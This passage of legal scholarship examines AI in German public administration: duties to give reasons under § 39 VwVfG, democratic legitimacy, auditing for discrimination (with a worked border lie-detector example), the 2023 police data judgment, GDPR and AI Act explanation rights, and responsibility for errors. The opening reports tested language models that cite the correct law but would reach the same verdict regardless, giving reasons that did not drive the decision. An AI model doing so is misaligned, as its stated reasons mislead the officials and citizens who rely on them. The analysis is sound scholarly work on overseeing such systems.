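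The test did not cover German law or the strongest commercial models. An unchanged verdict can be legitimate, because two different rules can lead to the same outcome, but this is unlikely to explain why verdicts almost never changed. At least some of the models tested cite the law correctly without relying on it.

A model that cites the right rule but would have reached the same verdict under an unrelated one poses an awkward problem for § 39. Lawyers mostly accept wrong reasons under that provision if the authority acted on them, but this model gives the right reason without having acted on it. Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, insists that the reasons must be the ones that led the authority to its decision. In his view, an official who signs an AI draft without examining it complies with § 39 in form but not in substance.

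Wischmeyer could reply that a statement of reasons was never a record of what caused the decision, and that a court can judge an argument without knowing where it came from. That works for judicial review, but such a statement does not make the authority decide rationally, because reasons that would have fitted any decision did not constrain this one. His warning against façades applies here. An official can repair the defect by reading the draft, looking up the provision and adopting the argument as her own, and what happened inside the model then matters no more than a colleague's passing remark. A fully automated procedure has no official to do this.

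### Who decides when a machine argues

Wischmeyer accepts that better supervision of the whole system may make up for an unexplained result on questions of fact, but he denies this for questions of law. If an authority omits the legal argument in a complex case because its software cannot supply one, more information about the software does not help. The problem is legitimacy rather than transparency, because the authority has in effect handed the decision to the system or its designers.

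This objection is serious in German constitutional law because the Federal Constitutional Court requires an unbroken chain of legitimation between the people and everyone who exercises state power. Voters elect a parliament, parliament elects the head of government, and the government appoints officials or has them appointed. The developers of a commercial language model are not part of that chain.

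A four-storey house, for example, has to "fit in" with its street. A model can write a tenable argument for treating the taller building at the corner as part of the standard, and another for ignoring it. If it nearly always produces the second, the town has a policy against taller houses that neither its council nor its building office adopted. Full disclosure would let residents see the policy, but they still couldn't vote anyone out for it. A court could correct the interpretation, but only for owners who sue.

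Wischmeyer's argument, as he worded it, assumes that a machine cannot argue, so the authority has to do without reasons. Models can now supply reasons, which refutes his assessment of what machines can do, but his own account of open texture suggests that the problem remains. Anyone who justifies a decision under an open norm also decides something, and a fluent text only makes that choice harder to spot. Wischmeyer does not spell out this step, but it fits his conclusion that delegating complex decisions raises the question of legitimacy.

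Huck draws a stricter conclusion than Wischmeyer did in 2020, although he concedes more to the technology. He thinks a language model can produce tenable arguments under German law but must never have the last word. He relies on Hans Kelsen, for whom a legal order is valid only if one presupposes a basic norm that tells people to obey it, and on H. L. A. Hart, for whom a legal order rests on a shared practice of recognising certain standards as law. According to Huck, a model can neither presuppose the norm nor take part in the practice, and it cannot take responsibility. Only a human who does these things can make a decision binding, however good the machine's argument is. He holds that if an AI in fact made the decisions, it would form a level of decision-making without legitimacy.

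This objection seems to rule out too much, since § 35a already allows rule-based software to issue binding notices without an official. Huck could answer that people wrote those rules and are responsible for them. That is a good answer, but it makes the objection depend on whether somebody accountable made the choice, rather than on what kind of thing a machine is. The objection is then much weaker in cases that leave no choice.

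In practice Huck leaves AI considerable room to prepare decisions. He considers this comparatively unproblematic for charges, fees and simple benefits, and would also allow it, under strict conditions, for standardised discretion in mass procedures. He thinks genuine balancing should remain with a person. He worries that AI use is moving faster than the law. Since March 2026 the federal government has been testing autonomous AI agents in 17 municipalities, including in naturalisation and housing procedures, while the VwVfG does not require prompts or model versions to be recorded.

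Others put more trust in legislation. In *AVG*, a statement for the Austrian digital rights organisation epicenter.works, Kneidinger and Lohninger welcome in principle a bill that gives AI in administrative procedure a legal basis. They argue that authorities already use such systems, and that the systems can improve decisions and make it easier for people to obtain their rights. Although such a statute settles who permitted the tool, it does not settle who chose between two tenable readings of an open norm.

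Wischmeyer thinks that a "new architecture of legitimacy" for administrative AI is possible, and warns against assuming that legal solutions are always better than technical ones, but he offers no design. In one modest version, the building office would decide the question of corner buildings itself and publish its answer in a guideline. Software could then apply the guideline and pass unusual plots to an official. The case would then be fairly trivial because the office had made a choice for which it can be held to account. This would not work for a hardship clause, which is meant for people whose circumstances nobody foresaw when writing the guidelines.

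## Checking for discrimination and keeping decisions open to challenge

A statement of reasons justifies a single decision. An authority can give tenable reasons in every case and still treat one group worse than another, and nobody will notice by reading the statements one by one.

Article 3 of the Basic Law makes all people equal before the law. Its third paragraph forbids the state to favour or disadvantage anyone because of sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, or religious or political opinions, and to disadvantage anyone because of a disability. Article 19(4) lets anyone whose rights a public authority has violated go to court. To use this right, a person has to suspect that something went wrong in her own case, but discrimination by software is often not visible in a single case. For example, a lie detector that treats averted eyes as a sign of deception will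 flag more travellers from places where people consider it rude to stare at an official, even if it has no information about where they come from.

In 2018 Wischmeyer counted anti-discrimination law among the fields that already regulate intelligent systems, and asked whether the existing rules need adapting. One reason to adapt them is that a ban on discrimination applies to how the state treats someone, and a risk score in a database is not yet treatment. The person scored usually has to wait for a decision based on the score before suing.

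### A difference that no single case shows

The invented border system shows why bias usually comes to light only across many cases, as Wischmeyer notes in the volume edited by Eifert. Suppose that its 9,900 truthful travellers, of whom it wrongly flagged 990, belong to two groups:

| | Truthful travellers | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7,920 | 594 | 7.5% |
| Group B | 1,980 | 396 | 20% |
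| Total | 9,900 | 990 | 10% |

Group B makes up a fifth of the truthful travellers but receives two fifths of the false alarms, 396 compared with 594 in group A. None of the 396 can see this disparity, because each knows only that the system flagged her. The difference doesn't show in the overall rate either, which would still be 10% if the system had wrongly flagged 792 people in group A and 198 in group B.

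An officer with the same weakness would be harder to catch. If she questioned 40 truthful travellers from group A and ten from group B, she would on average wrongly suspect three and two of them. An unbiased officer with a 10% error rate would suspect four and one. Nobody could infer bias from a difference of one traveller. Software repeats its errors at every desk and so produces enough cases to reveal a pattern, provided that the authority keeps the right records. For every traveller the system examined, an auditor would need:

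- the system's output, including for people it did not flag
- the software version and the threshold for a flag on that day, since an update can change the error rates
- the group to which the traveller belongs
- what the officer did next, and whether anyone later established that the traveller had told the truth

A log of flags alone would show that group B received 396 false alarms, but not out of how many. The last item is the hardest to obtain. If officers question only flagged travellers, nobody learns how many liars the system missed. Officers would also have to question a random sample of unflagged travellers.

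The third item conflicts with a long-standing practice in anti-discrimination law. Timo Rademacher, who wrote the chapter on responsibility in Eifert's volume, points out that testing a system for discriminatory effects generally requires representative data on the characteristics that must not influence its decisions. He sees a shift from the principle that a person's skin colour is nobody's business towards collecting such knowledge in the public interest. A border authority has everyone's nationality on file but not their ethnic origin, and recording ethnic origin would create a list that a less scrupulous government could misuse. An authority can reduce that danger by testing the system on volunteers or artificial data, although neither will necessarily resemble the people at the border.

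Even good records do not settle which comparison matters. Suppose that 80 of the 100 liars belong to group A and 20 to group B, and that the system catches 90% in each. Then 72 of the 666 flags in group A are correct (11%), compared with 18 of the 414 in group B (4%). An officer who gives every flag the same weight overrates flags more in group B. If lying is more common in one group, equal false-alarm rates no longer make flags equally reliable, and somebody has to decide which kind of equality Article 3 requires.

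### Facial recognition and predictive policing

Rademacher wants to hold AI to stricter standards than people, at least in some respects, because one central system affects more people than one official does. He argues that even if automatic facial recognition worked almost as well as human recognition, the police would not necessarily be allowed to use it on the same terms as a patrol officer. The argument is especially strong for errors that concentrate on one group, because a system that confuses faces from that group affects its members wherever it is used, not just on one officer's beat.

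Wischmeyer mentions predictive policing mainly as an example of AI used before the decision stage, so he says less about discrimination in policing than one might expect. This timing matters for equality because when a forecast leads police to send more patrols to a district, they check its residents more often. Nobody there receives an administrative act announcing the forecast, so § 39 VwVfG requires no reasons for it. More checks may also produce more recorded offences, which can be used in the next forecast.

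A simpler model solves only part of this. The police in North Rhine-Westphalia based their forecasting system on decision trees rather than neural networks. An auditor can read and check a tree's branches, but if the crime records reflect where officers patrolled in the past, the tree will still reproduce that pattern. Wischmeyer cites Hanno Kube's view that police law needs a different assessment from tax law, because police law involves wide discretion and is close to fundamental rights, while tax law mostly deals with numbers and non-discretionary decisions.

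### Who can use the new tools

Wischmeyer's "new architecture of reasons" is a collection of legal tools for learning about such systems and controlling them. He sketches most of these tools in a sentence or two. They differ a good deal in who can use them and in what they do not reveal.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Label stating that software was involved | The person affected | How much the software influenced the result |
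| Duties to inform and individual rights to information | The person affected | How the system treated other people |
| Access to the file | Parties to the procedure | Anything the authority did not record |
| Access to official information, public documentation | Anyone, including journalists | Why the system flagged a particular person |
| Reports to authorities | The authorities that receive them | Whatever the reporting office did not measure |
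| Expert supervision | A supervisor with access to the system | Which individual flags were wrong, if nobody can verify them |
| Trained courts | Someone who sues | Patterns among people who do not sue, unless a party or an expert supplies the data |
| More precise statutes | Officials, courts and citizens | Whether the software complies |

Access to official information is the most legally complicated. Germany has established rules on when an authority must disclose its internal guidelines, and these could apply to an algorithm if it counts as one. Wischmeyer thinks whether it counts depends on the system's architecture. A rule-based program resembles a guideline because someone wrote down its rules, but the numbers inside a trained model do not, and a citizen would learn nothing from reading them.

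Wischmeyer points to the German act on airline passenger data as an existing model for reporting duties. He also wants regulation to encourage research on explainable AI. In 2020 he did not rule out that mathematical methods would one day translate between the ways humans and machines recognise patterns.

The last row of the table follows a rule of thumb that Wischmeyer quotes from Kube: the more obscure the procedure, the more clearly the decision must follow from the statute. For example, a border statute could forbid officers to refuse entry solely because of a flag, which would give a traveller a clear ground for challenging such a refusal.

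Critics object that transparency rules create only an illusion of control, because receiving information does not give people the power to act on it. Wischmeyer replies that this is true only if the rules stop at transparency. He thinks information rights are useful only as part of a broader reform that also builds up expert supervisors and trains courts. This answers the objection in principle, but it depends on supervisors who were largely missing when he wrote. Rademacher noted in the same volume that nobody seemed to be setting up the central inspection agency for algorithms that many had called for, although lawmakers were giving regulators powers in individual sectors, such as media platforms.

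A supervisor also needs knowledge that often only the vendor has. Rademacher wants to transfer it before a crisis arises, and cites Wischmeyer's work on police law for the idea of doing so through procurement rules. For instance, an authority could refuse to buy a system unless the vendor provides error rates for each group and allows independent tests.

### The police data judgment

Hesse's police bought Gotham from the US company Palantir in 2017 and ran it as "hessenDATA". The software linked several police databases and could also analyse data from seized phones. By late 2022, 2,099 people had access. The police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them as a precaution against future crimes and the rest to avert a danger. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the power to use it as a precaution was unconstitutional, as was a similar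 power in Hamburg that the police there had not yet used.

The judges relied on the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data, rather than directly on Article 3. Automated analysis interferes with the right of everyone whose data it uses. This partly closes the gap in anti-discrimination law, because the interference begins with the analysis rather than with a later decision.

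Under the judgment, discrimination makes the interference more serious. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts that automation can prevent discrimination but sees a specific risk that automation will amplify it. The more the effects resemble disadvantages that Article 3(3) forbids, the less acceptable that risk is under the constitution. If a statute lets the police search large amounts of data for statistical patterns, safeguards must prevent the choice of data from having distorting or discriminatory effects.

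The judges consider it particularly serious when a machine assesses how dangerous a person is, and generally less serious when it only identifies dangerous places. That distinction makes sense for privacy but is less convincing for equality. If most residents of a street belong to one minority, a forecast about the street can burden them in much the same way as a forecast about the minority.

Under the judgment, the police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. Such systems can refine police profiles or create new ones, until people can hardly check the results and state oversight may become impossible. A danger is identifiable when specific facts point to a type of incident and to the people involved. If a statute allows analysis before that point, it must expressly exclude self-learning systems. Parliament has to set the basic limits itself, so a cautious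 configuration by the police is not enough. The judges added that rule-based software can also be too complex for its users and the people affected to understand.

Much of this fits Wischmeyer's approach, since the requirements vary with the context, the legislature bears the main responsibility, and general controls make up for what individuals cannot do. People rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, so administrative courts seldom get to review the practice. To compensate, the police must set, document and publish general criteria. Officers must justify each precautionary analysis in writing, and data protection officers may check samples. But learning systems are excluded from precautionary analysis by a fixed rule, which applies however closely they are supervised and leaves no room for case-by-case balancing.

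The judges did not decide whether the existing procedural safeguards are enough for AI, because the complainants had not adequately argued the point. The GFF, a civil rights organisation that supported the 2023 complaints, reports that two more are pending against rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

### Explanations under later European law

Article 15 GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Wischmeyer described its reach as limited and opposed an individual right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice gave the provision more force on 27 February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied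 to her data in reaching the result. A mathematical formula would not be sufficient, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome could be.

An authority can often provide that kind of explanation even for an opaque system, by running it again with altered data. This weakens Wischmeyer's claim that an individual right is not feasible. The method works well for an income or an address, but it is less clear what an altered facial expression would tell a traveller. It also does not show how the system treats groups. The traveller may learn that steadier eye contact would have prevented the flag, but not that the system flags 20% of truthful people in her group. On trade secrets, the Court came closer to Wischmeyer's preference for expert bodies. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides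 what the person may see.

The EU AI Act of 2024 combines individual rights with supervision. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras. It also bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

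Other systems, including lie detectors at borders and software that assesses claims to essential public benefits, count as high-risk. Public authorities must assess how most such systems affect fundamental rights before using them, inform the people concerned, and generally keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Bodies that protect equality and other fundamental rights can demand the documentation. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For border control, however, authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so journalists and researchers cannot consult it.

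The Act originally scheduled the high-risk rules for 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest. Systems that public authorities used before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2030 to comply. These rules give Wischmeyer's supervisors a much firmer basis than they had in 2020. However, an auditor can use a log to find the difference between groups A and B only if someone can link its entries to group membership and to what later turned out to be true.

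### Who answers for the errors

An audit that finds the difference does not settle who is responsible for it. Rademacher quotes Wischmeyer's view that entirely new structures of responsibility are unnecessary, although distributing the burdens is difficult, and largely agrees. Rademacher himself relies on familiar tools: bans on certain technologies or uses, substantive rules, supervisory institutions and procedures, liability, and penalties. He thinks machines could take over much of this work, since software can test other software, and that an insurance scheme can pay for damage nobody intended.

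Blame is the exception. The legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed treating software agents as responsible actors in their own right, by analogy with companies. Rademacher objects that this concerns only who pays compensation. Blaming software is meaningless, so criminal law has to keep human contributions identifiable. In the border example, compensation might satisfy the 396 travellers in group B, but people chose the threshold and decided not to compare the groups. An authority that records who made these decisions can hold those people to account, whereas Wischmeyer's tools mostly show how the system behaves.

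Rademacher and Wischmeyer also differ on the duty to give reasons. Rademacher reads § 39 VwVfG as requiring only the reason that determined the action, which could well be that the computer was right in 95% of test cases. He treats whether the law should accept such a decision as a question of substantive law. His reading is simpler than Wischmeyer's but more dangerous for equality, because a system that is right in 95% of cases overall can have a much higher error rate in a small group.

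Schleswig-Holstein's 2022 act on information technology gives people affected by an AI decision the right to demand a human review. The traveller no longer has to prove a flaw in the system before a person looks at her case. But the reviewer sees only one case, not the pattern across cases, and she may defer to the software as readily as any other official. Rademacher mentions a proposal from medicine to insert false diagnoses at random to keep doctors alert, and suggests letting people and machines compete on the same cases where this does not reduce efficiency. An authority could adapt the first idea by giving reviewers files with known errors and counting how many they catch. If reviewers miss most of the errors, the right to human review gives affected people very little protection.
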